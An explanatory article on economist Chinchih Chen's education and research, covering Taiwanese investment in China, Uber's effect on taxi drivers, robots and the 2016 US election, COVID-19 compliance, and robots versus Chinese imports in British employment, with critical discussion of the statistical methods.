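# Chinchih Chen: career and research on technology, trade and jobs

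## Education, research posts and the method behind the robot papers

Chinchih Chen is an economist who studies labour markets, technological change and international trade, and lectures in economics at the University of Roehampton in London. Chen was previously a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the University of Oxford, and wrote papers with three colleagues there, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Giorgio Presidente. These papers cover Uber drivers, the 2016 American election, compliance with COVID-19 rules, Chinese imports and industrial robots. The robot papers use the same measure of how exposed a place is to automation, and almost all their findings depend on it.

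### Taipei, London and the doctoral thesis

According to the University of Roehampton, Chen received a BA in economics from National Taiwan University in Taipei in 2001 and an MBA there in 2003, with a thesis on smart-card payments. Chen began a master's in public and economic policy (MPA) at the London School of Economics in 2007 and finished it in 2009. Chen then went straight on to a PhD in economic geography at the school, which awarded the degree in July 2014. Both the master's dissertation and the doctorate were about Taiwanese firms investing in China.

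Chen's thesis, *Essays on agglomeration, trade costs and foreign direct investment* (2014), has three chapters on how these things affect where firms invest. Agglomeration is the clustering of firms in the same area, where they can share suppliers, workers and local knowledge. Trade costs include freight and the expense of finding information, selling and looking after customers at a distance. Foreign direct investment is setting up or controlling a business abroad, such as a factory, rather than buying a few shares in one.

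In the first, Chen studied Taiwanese projects in Chinese provinces from 1991 to 1996. Provinces further from Taiwan attracted less investment, and provinces that already had Taiwanese firms in the same industry attracted more. The second result is harder to interpret, because newcomers may follow their compatriots or may choose the same province for the same reason, such as access to a port.

The second chapter has a cleaner design. No direct flights or ships had crossed the Taiwan Strait since 1949, so a trip from Taipei to Shanghai, usually through Hong Kong, took at least five hours. Direct flights began in 2008 and cut the trip to about an hour and a half. By 2011 they reached 25 of China's 31 provinces. In a working-paper version, *Does the Distance Matter?* (2014), Chen treated the flights as a natural experiment and used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over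 time between places to remove their fixed differences. Chen counted every province as treated from 2008 and compared provinces by their distance from Taipei. After 2008 Taiwanese investment spread outwards, and a province 10 percent further away gained roughly half a percent more new projects, relative to the years before.

The estimate holds up when Chen controls for local wages, market size, railways and existing clusters of firms. But many combinations of province and industry had no Taiwanese investment, and when Chen switched to a Poisson model, which suits counts with many zeros, the effect kept its sign but lost statistical significance. Chen also found a significant effect through the cost of shipping goods but not through industries' need for face-to-face meetings. This is surprising because the new routes mostly carried passengers, which should have helped industries that rely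 on such meetings (direct air freight reached only two provinces in 2008 and five in 2011). Direct sea freight also opened in December 2008, so the flights may not account for the whole effect.

Chapter three distinguishes two motives for investing abroad. A firm makes a horizontal investment when it copies its home production in a foreign market to avoid the cost of exporting there. It makes a vertical investment when it moves one stage of production to wherever that stage is cheaper, and then has to ship parts between its plants. Distance should therefore discourage vertical investment more than horizontal. Chen tested this in *The Impact of Trade Costs on Horizontal and Vertical FDI Locations* (2014), using 3,023 new Chinese affiliates of listed Taiwanese manufacturers.

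The data did not record what parents and affiliates shipped to each other, so Chen inferred the relationship from American input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. An affiliate in the parent's own industry counted as horizontal (1,599 affiliates), and one in an industry that supplies the parent's counted as vertical (1,361). Vertical affiliates were indeed closer to Taiwan than horizontal ones. The sorting is rough because any recorded purchase between two industries was enough to make an affiliate a "supplier", but Chen got similar results with stricter cut-offs. Chen presented the chapter at a Regional Studies Association conference in London in November 2014, under the title *The Impact of Trade Costs on Horizontal and Vertical FDI*.

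None of this work is about automation, but the flights chapter uses the same basic method as the later robot papers. A change arrives everywhere at about the same time, some places are more exposed to it for reasons that long predate it, and the economist compares the more exposed places with the less exposed ones.

### The Oxford programme and its funder

The Oxford Martin School (2015) announced its Programme on Technology and Employment in January 2015 as a major part of a partnership with the bank Citi. Frey led it with Michael Osborne. Their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment* was the source of the often-repeated estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. Frey studied economics, history and management at Lund University and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey*, now directs the School's Future of Work programme and holds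 a post in AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute.

The two programmes appear to be one programme under successive names. The aims stated in the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work* match those of 2015 almost word for word. Citi supports the programme, and Frey leads it. Chen's job title changed along with the name, from postdoctoral researcher on Technology and Employment in 2017 to Oxford Martin Fellow on Future of Work in 2020.

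Thor Berger was a researcher on the same programme and co-wrote the Uber and election papers. Giorgio Presidente, also an economist at the School, worked with Chen and Frey on the COVID-19 and Britain research. He has written separately about robots in Indonesia and how labour-market institutions affect investment in automation.

Citi funded the academic research as well as the programme's public work. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) acknowledge the bank's funding in *Automation or Globalization?*, their paper on robots and Chinese imports in Britain. A bank that advises investors has an obvious interest in automation, but it is less clear that it would want research to reach a particular conclusion about jobs.

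Chen also contributed to *Technology at Work*, a series of reports that the School and Citi publish together for a wider readership. *Technology at Work v3.0* (Wilkie, Frey and colleagues, 2017) lists Chen as one of thirteen authors, most of them Citi analysts. It covers online shopping and warehouses, and estimates that 80 percent of jobs in transport, warehousing and logistics were susceptible to automation. Chen is also listed as an author of *Technology at Work v5.0* (Frey, Ainley and colleagues, 2020), on remote work during the pandemic. The author lists don't show who wrote which passages. The School's notice for the report in between, *Technology at Work v4.0* (2019), names only Frey.

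The dates of Chen's two university posts are less certain than those of the degrees. A working paper from December 2014 still lists Chen at the London School of Economics. Chen was at Oxford by January 2017, the date of the Uber working paper, and the University of Oxford's *The Uber effect* names Chen as a researcher on the programme. The October 2022 version of the British robot paper still lists Chen at the Oxford Martin School. Roehampton gives no start date for either post. The move to Roehampton probably came after that paper, but this is a guess because affiliations on papers are often out of date.

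### Counting robots where nobody has counted them

In the robot papers, Chen and the co-authors study what happened to employment as machines arrived, so they need to know where the machines are. Estimates like the 80 percent for warehouses concern what machines could do.

Their counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that gathers figures from nearly all the world's robot suppliers. The federation defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that works without a human operator, for example to weld, pack or assemble. The definition excludes software and AI, so a call centre could use them to automate every job and add nothing to the count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

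The federation publishes robot numbers by country and industry for each year from 1993, but not by town. For example, it gives a figure for robots in British car making but not for robots in Coventry.

The way round this is a shift-share measure, which spreads industry-wide changes over places according to each industry's share of local jobs. The places should ideally be local labour markets, areas within which most people both live and work. For each industry, the authors take the rise in the number of robots and divide it by the industry's workforce, in thousands, at the start. Then they add up:

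exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the industry's rise in robots per thousand workers)

An example with two invented towns shows how exposure is calculated. Car making added 10 robots per thousand workers, while every other industry added 0.5. Town A has 20 percent of its jobs in car making, so its exposure is 0.20 × 10 plus 0.80 × 0.5, or 2.4. Town B has only 2 percent, so its exposure is 0.02 × 10 plus 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.69. Exposure is a prediction from the local mix of industries and uses no count of the robots in either town. Town A would score 2.4 even if its own car plant had bought none.

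The next step is to check whether employment fell more in places with greater exposure to robots. Researchers usually measure this with the employment-to-population ratio, the percentage of the population in work. Suppose the ratio fell by 2.4 percentage points in Town A and 0.69 points in Town B, a difference of 1.71 points. If Town A's exposure was also higher by 1.71 robots per thousand workers, each extra robot per thousand workers goes with a loss of one percentage point. A regression makes this comparison across hundreds of places at once, while holding constant things like region and the population's age and education.

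In the British paper, Chen and the co-authors closely follow the design that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used in their 2020 study of the United States, partly to make the results comparable. The American study found that robots had reduced employment.

### Old job shares and other countries' robots

Chen and colleagues study changes between the early 1990s and 2007, but they describe each British area by the share of jobs each industry had there in 1984, the earliest year with usable local data. If a carmaker expects robots and cuts jobs in advance, later job shares will already reflect the robots whose effect the economists want to measure. The 1984 shares largely predate such cuts.

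The other is that the robot figures come from abroad. If demand for British cars booms, factories in Britain may buy robots and also hire people, which could make it look as if the robots created the jobs. A slump could mislead in the opposite direction. The authors therefore use an instrument, a stand-in variable meant to isolate the part of exposure that local conditions did not cause. Their instrument is the average rise in robots in each industry across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of Britain in automation, and a good year for a factory in the West Midlands is unlikely to affect how many robots Swedish factories buy. The five-country figures track the British ones closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

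In the main British regressions, the authors use this five-country measure directly instead of the British one. A unit of exposure then means one more robot per thousand workers as measured in those five countries. British industry's rate of robot use was 50 to 70 percent lower, so converting the estimate into jobs lost per British robot requires care about which robots it refers to.

Using foreign robot adoption as an instrument does not remove the effects of other changes that hit the same industry across Europe. If car making was losing workers all over Europe because production was moving to cheaper countries, for example, the instrument would pick that up too. This is a serious worry because the measure depends on very few industries. In the British data, cars, plastics and chemicals together supply 94 percent of its predictive power, so the comparison is largely between places that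 specialised in those industries and places that did not. To test whether the exposed places were already on a different path, Chen and colleagues checked employment changes between 1984 and 1991, when robots were still rare, and found no significant link with exposure. That makes an older decline a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out some other shock to the same industries after 1991.

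### Comparing places is not counting the country's jobs

Even a perfect instrument would leave open whether robots reduced employment in the country as a whole. Economists distinguish a displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, from a productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows. The displacement effect tends to occur in the town with the factory, while the productivity effect can occur anywhere, for example where customers pay less for a car and spend the savings locally.

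If cheaper goods also raised the ratio by 2 points in every town in the country, Town A would lose only 0.4 points instead of 2.4, and Town B would gain 1.31 points instead of losing 0.69. The gap between them would still be 1.71 points, so the regression would still give a loss of one point per robot, even if most of the country resembled Town B and robots had raised national employment. The estimate can also understate the loss. If laid-off workers in Town A stop buying things made in Town B, both towns lose, and the comparison misses whatever loss they share.

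Multiplying the local estimate by the number of robots in the country therefore gives a national total only if effects in one place don't spill over into others. Chen and colleagues suspect that they do in Britain, where foreign multinationals make up a relatively large share of the economy. They suggest that the gains from automation went to firms scattered across the country, which may have hired workers far from the places that lost jobs.

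## Uber drivers and the 2016 US election: papers with Berger and Frey, 2017 to 2018

In their January 2017 Uber paper, Chen, Berger and Frey compared American cities that had Uber with those that did not yet have it. They knew when Uber had started in each city, so they did not need an exposure measure like the one in the robot papers. Uber's app matches passengers with self-employed drivers, and the company takes a cut of each fare, so the threat to taxi drivers comes from other drivers rather than automation. In their 2018 election paper, the three studied robots, using the shift-share measure with votes instead of jobs as the outcome.

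### Taxi drivers before and after Uber

Taxi drivers' pay changes for many reasons, so a fall after Uber's arrival doesn't by itself show that Uber caused it. Difference-in-differences, the method used in Chen's flights chapter, uses other cities to estimate what would have happened without Uber. Suppose hourly pay falls from $15 to $14 in a city that gets Uber, and rises from $15 to $15.50 over the same years in a city that doesn't. If pay in the Uber city would otherwise also have risen by 50 cents, Uber lowered it by $1.50 an hour, not $1. The method's weak point is the assumption that, without Uber, pay in the two cities would have moved in parallel.

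Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, applied this method to the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States from 2009 to 2015. Uber launched in San Francisco in May 2010 and had reached nearly every major city by the end of the period. The figures on drivers come from the American Community Survey, which covers one percent of the population each year. The paper records only whether Uber was present in a city, not how many Uber cars operated there.

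Uber may have picked cities where demand for rides was already growing, in which case cities with and without Uber would not have followed parallel trends even if Uber had never arrived. To address this, the authors let each city follow its own straight-line trend. They also compare taxi drivers with bus drivers, and separately with truck, delivery and tractor drivers, in the same city. A local boom should help all of these drivers, while Uber competes only with taxis. So if the gap between taxi and bus drivers changes when Uber arrives, and changes more than in cities without Uber, a boom is a less likely explanation. Economists call this comparison a triple-difference design.

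Taxi drivers' labour supply rose by a little under 10 percent relative to either group, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. The abstract also mentions earnings, but the working paper's tables report this comparison only for labour supply.

### The claim of 50 percent more drivers

The most widely reported result was that the number of self-employed taxi drivers in a city rose by almost 50 percent after Uber arrived. The Oxford Martin School (2017) announced this in a press release, *New research shows Uber has led to a 10 per cent drop*, in which Frey said that Uber had "created more jobs than it has destroyed". Fortune (2017) also reported that Uber had on average increased employment for both waged and self-employed drivers.

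The figure comes from a regression coefficient of 0.387, which means a rise of 47 percent because the outcome is in logarithms. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 0.325. The 95 percent range, about two standard errors either side, runs from a fall of 22 percent to a rise of 178 percent, with zero well inside it. The outcome measures hours and weeks of work, so even the central estimate doesn't mean 47 percent more drivers.

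Berger and colleagues were more careful than the press release. They wrote that their estimates of the employment effects were imprecise and mostly not statistically significant, though they also called the rise in self-employment "striking".

The pay result is only a little stronger. Waged drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to cities without Uber, a statistically significant drop. With the separate city trends added, the fall shrinks to about 8 percent and is no longer significant (a coefficient of -0.082 with a standard error of 0.057). Self-employed drivers appeared to earn up to 10 percent more per hour, but that estimate is too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

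Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) kept the title *Drivers of disruption?* for the version in the *European Economic Review* but changed the emphasis. They still report an earnings fall of about 10 percent, now for "incumbent taxi drivers", and find no significant effect on those drivers' labour supply. The new abstract omits the "marked relative shift towards self-employment" reported in the 2017 abstract. They also added an event study, which follows the effect year by year around Uber's arrival, and used Google searches to estimate how heavily people in each city used the service. They now use the comparison with bus, tractor and truck drivers to support the earnings result. The School's web page for the journal article still includes the claim of almost 50 percent more self-employed drivers.

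### What tax records added

Economists recognized a problem with the basic design only later. Suppose Uber lowers taxi pay by 2 percent every year after it arrives, and it reaches one city in 2012 and another in 2014. In 2014 pay falls by 2 percent in both, so comparing them that year would show no effect, because Uber is still lowering pay in the city used as the benchmark. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, warns that many studies of ride-hailing have this weakness and calls for new estimates with methods that avoid it. Hall is writing about traffic and public transport, but the 2017 Uber paper uses the same design, and almost every large city had Uber by the end of the period it studies.

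In *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues argue that the Uber paper cannot show what happened to people who were already driving taxis. Its estimates for all drivers mix those people with newcomers who joined because of Uber. Its estimates for waged drivers exclude the newcomers, but also exclude most of the existing drivers, who were self-employed. In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 waged drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones.

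Abraham and colleagues used tax records to follow the same drivers from before Uber until 2016. In cities with no cap on taxi numbers, drivers who had earned less than $12,000 a year were 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year once Uber had been there for four years. Higher earners were no more likely to quit, but those who stayed made about $1,200 a year less than they otherwise would have, a loss of almost 7 percent. Low earners who stayed lost about $600.

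In cities that limited the number of taxis, the loss disappeared for low earners and was about two-thirds smaller for high earners, and in New York drivers' earnings rose slightly. This seems to conflict with the 10 percent figure, because most of the largest American cities have such limits and the Uber paper covers only large cities. Both results can still be right, because the tax figures are yearly earnings of self-employed drivers and the 10 percent is the hourly pay of waged ones. A rough estimate from expenses in the tax records suggests that drivers in cities without limits drove about 80 miles a week more after Uber came. If so, their hourly earnings fell by more than their yearly earnings.

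The tax records show far more growth in self-employment than the Uber paper found. Abraham and colleagues count more than three times as many self-employed drivers in the industry in 2016 as in 2013. Many Uber drivers had another main job, so a survey that asks about people's main occupation misses them. The 50 percent claim had weak statistical support, but it probably understated how many people took up driving.

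### From the Luddites to American voters

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) begin *Political machinery* with the British Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 14 percent. Hand-loom weavers did worst, as the power loom pushed their pay down to bare subsistence. Most workers could not vote, so they petitioned Parliament and smashed machines. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1813. This was a bigger army than Wellington took to fight Napoleon in 1808.

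Chen, Berger and Frey see a similar pattern in the United States. From 1979 to 2013, productivity grew by 65 percent, while hourly pay for four-fifths of the workforce grew by 8 percent. They blame much of this on automation, which replaced routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale and pushed people without degrees into worse-paid work or out of work. Unlike the Luddites, these workers can vote. The economist Wassily Leontief once joked that horses might have fared better on farms if they could have joined the Democratic party.

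Chen, Berger and Frey acknowledge that Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign. Their argument holds as long as voters were unhappy enough with their prospects to want radical change, even if they didn't blame robots. Some jobless Americans did blame technology, though. In a 2014 survey of those aged 25 to 54, 35 percent gave jobs lost to technology as a reason they weren't working, and 32 percent gave jobs going overseas.

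### Robots and the swing to Trump

To test the argument, Frey and colleagues calculated the rise in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015 for the 722 local labour markets that cover the mainland United States. They compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Axios (2018), in *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016*, wrongly described the robot figures as local data.

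With no other factors in the regression, each extra robot per thousand workers is associated with a Republican gain of 2.015 percentage points. This implies that Trump's gain was 1.33 points bigger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. However, places with many robots also tend to be more rural and have fewer graduates, and both traits are themselves associated with support for Trump.

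The authors therefore add controls for unemployment, age, race, education, the share of jobs in manufacturing, offshoring, routine work and Chinese imports. The estimate falls to 1.244, and then to 0.545 when they compare counties only with others in the same state. It is still statistically significant, but the difference between the two example counties is now about a third of a point. More than half of the 1.244 estimate came from differences between states, which could reflect anything that affected a whole state, such as how hard each party campaigned there.

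The preferred estimate, 1.309, includes all these controls and uses an instrument. As in the British paper, the authors use old job shares, here from 1980 instead of 2011. But they still multiply those shares by the growth of robots in American industries, so the estimate would also attribute to robots the effect of any other shock to American car making between 2011 and 2015 that changed how car towns voted.

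Another instrument, which combines the 1980 job shares with robot growth in ten European countries, should help with that. It gives 1.584 with the labour-market and demographic controls, close to the preferred figure. With the full set of controls it gives 6.758, with a standard error of 5.927, and the European figures hardly predict American exposure. The statistic that measures how well they predict it is 1.0, and economists usually want at least 10. Frey and colleagues advise more caution with these results but still call them "broadly in line" with the others. That description is too generous to the second estimate, which is five times the preferred figure and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

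The evidence linking robots to votes also has a gap. Chen, Berger and Frey cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that robots cost American jobs in the 1990s and early 2000s, but they don't test whether robots did so between 2011 and 2015. Because the votes are county totals, the people who switched to Trump may not be the people who lost work to machines, and could instead be their neighbours or retired people.

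### Would Clinton have won with fewer robots?

To find out whether robots decided the election, Chen, Berger and Frey multiply 1.309 by each county's rise in exposure to robots and by the percentage of that rise they remove. This gives the share of the vote Trump would have lost there. They convert the shares into votes and add them up by state to see who would have won.

With 10 percent less growth in exposure, Michigan is the only state that switches to Clinton. With 75 percent less, Wisconsin switches too, but Trump still wins the Electoral College by 280 to 258. Clinton wins only when almost all the growth is removed, which gives her Pennsylvania by 0.01 percent of the vote, or roughly 600 votes out of six million. The preferred estimate of the effect is 1.309, with a standard error of 0.381. If the true effect were 1.28, Trump would keep Pennsylvania.

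The paper does not repeat this exercise with the smaller estimate of 0.545. The last column of the table does so from the published margins, multiplying each state's shift by 0.545/1.309, or about 0.42. This is a new calculation, not a result from Frey and colleagues.

| Trump's lead, % of votes | Actual | 75% less growth | 95% less growth | 95% less, using 0.545 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | -2.92 | -3.75 | -1.43 |
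| Wisconsin | 0.76 | -0.05 | -0.26 | 0.34 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.15 | -0.01 | 0.42 |
| Electoral votes, Trump to Clinton | 306 to 232 | 280 to 258 | 260 to 278 | 290 to 248 |

With the smaller estimate of 0.545, only Michigan flips and Trump wins comfortably. Chen, Berger and Frey would consider that estimate too low, because they think the simple comparison understates the effect of robots. Their argument depends on the 1980 instrument being valid.

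As with jobs, neither version counts effects that robots had equally on every county, such as changing what both candidates talked about. The authors themselves advise readers to interpret the exercise carefully. It offers suggestive evidence about Michigan, where the lead was tiny and exposure to robots was high, but only weak evidence about who would have become president.

### Later evidence on robots and voting

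The claim is about how far places moved towards the Republicans, and a county can move a long way and still vote Democratic. Inverse relayed what is therefore a weak objection from the writer Brian Alexander, that the most robot-heavy county in the country, probably the one around Toledo, Ohio, leaned to Clinton.

Acemoglu makes a more useful observation, quoted in Reason's *Was Trump Elected to Take Revenge on Job-Stealing Robots?*, that the swing to the Republicans between 2008 and 2016 was quite a bit stronger in the areas most affected by robots, with little sign of this in earlier presidential elections. That makes it less likely that these areas had simply been drifting Republican for decades. But it doesn't explain why robots, which had been eliminating jobs since the 1990s, had so little effect on votes until Trump stood. Perhaps no earlier candidate offered such a break with the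 status quo, or perhaps something else about 2016 appealed to the same industrial towns.

Traverso (2025), in *Automation, Trade and Political Outcomes*, directly disagrees with Frey and colleagues. Traverso estimated the effects of robots and Chinese imports together on American elections between 2002 and 2010. In areas with more robots, seats in Congress were less likely to switch to the Republicans, and conservative Republicans were less likely to win, even though 2010 was a very good year for the party. Most estimates for Republican vote shares were not significant. One explanation Traverso suggests is that skilled workers, who may have been more Republican, moved away from areas affected by robots.

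These results can't settle what happened in 2016, and Traverso leaves the question open for the years after 2010. But they count against a general rule that people who lose out to robots turn to the radical right. Chen, Frey and Presidente later looked for a similar link in the Brexit vote.

Frey and colleagues ended the election paper by warning that automation would become a bigger political problem as AI spread to work such as translation and driving. The first evidence on AI and voting suggests the opposite. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Where demand for AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. They attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the party in the White House for a good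 local economy, and partly to an inflow of graduates, who lean Democratic. However, their measure is based on job adverts, so it reflects where employers were hiring people to work with AI, not where machines were taking jobs, which was the election paper's concern.

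## COVID-19 rules, and robots and Chinese imports in Britain: papers with Frey and Presidente, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Chen and Frey began working with Presidente on why people obeyed lockdowns more in some countries than in others. In 2022 the three published a paper on Britain that compares robots and Chinese imports as causes of job losses, then examines whether either affected the Brexit vote.

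### Who stayed at home

In *Culture and Contagion* (2021), Chen, Frey and Presidente asked whether people complied less with COVID-19 rules in individualistic countries, where people tend to value personal freedom above conformity. They took individualism scores from surveys by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They measured compliance by how much more time people spent at home once their government ordered them to, using Google's location data for 111 countries from February to June 2020. An order raised time at home by 7.1 percent in a country with average individualism. The rise was about a quarter smaller in a country one standard deviation more individualistic.

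Individualistic countries also differ in other ways. After the authors allowed for income, democracy, past epidemics and case numbers, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser test than the usual 5 percent. They also compared American counties, estimating individualism from residents' ancestry. There the effect lost significance when they allowed for wages, but regained it when they also restricted the comparison to counties in the same state on the same day. *Cultural antecedents of virus transmission* (2022) reports that individuals who scored higher on individualism admitted breaking distancing rules more often.

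*Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compared political systems across more than 130 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and did more contact tracing, but people in democracies complied more, in that travel fell further under equally strict rules. In the first estimates, from spring 2020, the same restrictions were about 20 percent less effective in autocracies. Greater compliance in democracies works against the first result in a country like the United States, which is democratic but has the world's highest individualism score.

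In the press release *Autocratic regimes less effective than democracies in responding to Covid-19*, Spinks (2023) reports that social capital was about 30 percent higher in democracies. The headline is too strong, because the study measured travel, not infections or deaths. Google also has no mobility data for China, the best-known case of a strict lockdown. The main weakness is that governments choose how strict to be. Frey suggests in the press release that autocracies took tougher measures because they had been less successful in getting people to comply. If so, poor compliance partly caused the strictness, which makes it hard to estimate how strictness affected compliance.

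### Robots and imports in 352 areas

In *Automation or Globalization?*, Chen and colleagues study employment between 1991 and 2007 in 352 local authority districts of England, Scotland and Wales, which they call cities. Districts match local labour markets poorly because many people commute across their boundaries. To reduce this problem, they merge London boroughs into larger units. They end the study in 2007 to exclude the financial crisis and the uncertainty before Brexit.

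Britain had few robots, 0.34 per thousand workers in 1993 and 0.6 in 2007. China's share of British imports grew faster, from about 1 percent in the 1990s to around 8 percent by 2007, mostly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

For robots, the authors use the shift-share measure based on five other European countries. They measure imports the same way, taking the rise in Chinese imports in each industry, in thousands of dollars per worker, and spreading it over the districts according to 1984 job shares. The import figures also come from abroad, from eight rich countries including Australia, Germany and Japan.

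The towns exposed to robots were mostly not the ones exposed to Chinese competition, so a regression can separate the two effects. Robots went mainly into cars, plastics and chemicals, while Chinese imports grew most in electronics and textiles. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure is only 0.05. Coventry and Solihull, which specialise in cars, are among the places most exposed to robots. Wales had a lot of exposure to Chinese imports and little to robots.

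In a regression that included both robots and Chinese imports, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.52 percentage points, and $1,000 more imports per worker lowered it by 0.11. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent ranges of 0.10 to 0.94 for robots and almost zero to 0.21 for imports. They also don't show which mattered more, since a robot and $1,000 are arbitrary units. It is fairer to compare the effects of a one-standard-deviation difference between areas, which are 0.16 points for robots and 0.13 for imports.

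### From percentage points to jobs

Chen and colleagues convert the robot estimate into jobs. Not everyone works, so one robot per thousand workers is only 0.56 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.52 points in the ratio means 5.2 fewer jobs per thousand people. The loss per robot is therefore:

0.0052 / 0.56 × 1,000 = about 9 jobs

Britain added 3,592 robots over the period according to the paper, and 9 × 3,592 gives 32,328 jobs.

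For imports, $1,000 per worker is $560 per person, and the same method gives a loss of 0.002 jobs for every $1,000, or one job for every $500,000. The paper gives the rise in Chinese imports as $10,554,500. At that rate, Britain would have lost 21 jobs. The paper's total of 21,109 is correct only if the import figure is in thousands of dollars, or about $10.6 billion.

The robot total has more serious problems. The 0.52 refers to robots in the five European countries, but the authors multiply it by the number of robots added in Britain, which used far fewer robots. If Britain also added only 40 robots for every 100 added in those countries, the loss per British robot would be about 23 jobs instead of 9.

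The count of 3,592 also looks too low. It matches the rise from 0.34 to 0.6 robots per thousand workers only if Britain had about 14 million workers, roughly half the real number. Both problems suggest that the total is an underestimate, but any jobs that automation created in other parts of the country would make it an overestimate. The authors themselves advise caution.

### Testing the estimate

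The table shows how the estimates change when Chen and colleagues alter the regression. Each figure is the change in the employment-to-population ratio in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

| Regression | One more robot per thousand workers | $1,000 more Chinese imports per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and imports separately | -0.62 (0.21) | -0.13 (0.05) |
| Both together (main result) | -0.52 (0.22) | -0.11 (0.05) |
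| Separately, leaving out car making (robots) or electronics (imports) | -1.17 (0.41) | -0.17 (0.07) |
| Both, 1993 to 2015 | -0.25 (0.10) | -0.10 (0.02) |
| Both, allowing for computers and other capital | -0.44 (0.22) | -0.07 (0.06) |
| Both, allowing for other trade and foreign investment | -0.90 (0.49) | -0.17 (0.07) |

Because the robot measure depends so heavily on car making, plastics and chemicals, other problems in those industries could look like an effect of robots. When the authors leave out car making, the robots-only estimate nearly doubles, from -0.62 to -1.17, and remains significant, so car towns alone can't explain the result. Plastics and chemicals are still in the measure, though, and the authors don't report what happens without them. The larger estimate doesn't mean that robots outside car plants did twice as much harm, because without the most automated industry, exposure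 varies much less between places and one robot per thousand workers is a far bigger difference.

The effect of imports is no longer significant in the regression that controls for computers and other capital. Chen and colleagues suggest that imports may partly reflect British firms adopting new technology. For manufacturing jobs alone, the effect of imports remains significant with the same controls.

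The robot estimate is less robust to the trade controls, which cover exports, imports from countries other than China, foreign investment and how easily firms could move local jobs abroad. With these controls but without Chinese imports, the estimate is -0.58 with a standard error of 0.47, so it is no longer significant. Adding Chinese imports brings it to -0.90, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

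The authors point out that the estimate did not shrink and that the standard error doubled, a sign that robots and the new controls overlap. They are right about the statistics, but the overlap is a problem. Places with more robots also had distinctive changes in their other trade, and 352 districts are too few to show clearly which of the two caused job losses.

When the authors allow for computers and other capital, a robot per thousand workers lowers total employment by 0.44 points but manufacturing employment by only 0.20, so more than half of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing. Laid-off factory workers spend less in local shops, which could explain some of this. The exposed places may also have been struggling for reasons unrelated to robots.

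### Four estimates for Britain

In an earlier working paper, Chen and Frey estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the ratio by 1.18 points, more than twice the 2022 figure. Technequality's *Deliverable D1.5*, a 2021 report from an EU-funded project, gives 0.94 for Britain, and Chen and Frey (2024), in *Robots and reshoring*, give 0.39. Both figures come from comparisons of several European countries.

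The working paper covers the same 352 areas and years as the 2022 paper, so the drop from 1.18 to 0.52 must come from how the authors measured exposure and employment or from what they held constant. The import estimate fell even more, from 0.78 to 0.11. The 2022 paper does not discuss the earlier figures, although Presidente had joined as an author by then and the change alters the conclusion about jobs a good deal. At 1.18 points, the calculation above would give 21 jobs per robot and about 75,000 in total.

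Chen and Frey found job losses in Britain each time, which gives some reassurance about the direction of the effect. Their estimates of its size are much less consistent. In the table above, reasonable changes to a single paper's method can move the estimate from 0.25 to 1.17, so the figure of "nine jobs per robot" is not very reliable.

### Why Britain should have lost fewer jobs per robot

Chen and colleagues chose Britain partly to test a prediction of the task model, which they take from Acemoglu and Restrepo. In this model, making a product involves many tasks. Machines do a share of them, κ (kappa), and people do the rest. Firms first automate the tasks at which machines have the greatest advantage over people. If they automate slightly more, the demand for labour, n, changes by:

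d ln n / dκ = ((σ − 1) / σ) × d ln y / dκ − 1 / (1 − κ)

Here y is output, and σ (sigma), which is greater than 1, measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. The first term is the productivity effect, and the second, 1 / (1 − κ), is the displacement effect.

If machines do 10 percent of the tasks and firms automate one more percentage point, people lose 1 of the 90 points they still had, so displacement lowers the demand for labour by 1.1 percent. If machines already do half the tasks, people lose 1 of 50 points, and displacement lowers demand by 2 percent. The productivity effect raises the demand for labour, but it gets smaller as automation advances because machines already do the most suitable tasks.

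If σ is 3, any rise in output raises labour demand by two-thirds as much in percentage terms. If the early step raises output by 1.5 percent, it adds 1 percent to labour demand, and the net loss is 0.1 percent. If the later step raises output by 0.6 percent, it adds 0.4 percent, and the net loss is 1.6 percent.

A country with few robots should therefore lose fewer jobs for each robot it adds, and might even gain some. Britain had far fewer robots than the United States, yet Chen and colleagues found that it lost at least as many jobs per robot as Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated for the United States.

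Chen and colleagues think this is because multinationals spread the productivity effect too widely for a comparison of districts to detect. Foreign investment in Britain, relative to the size of the economy, was about twice the average for rich countries and almost three times the American level.

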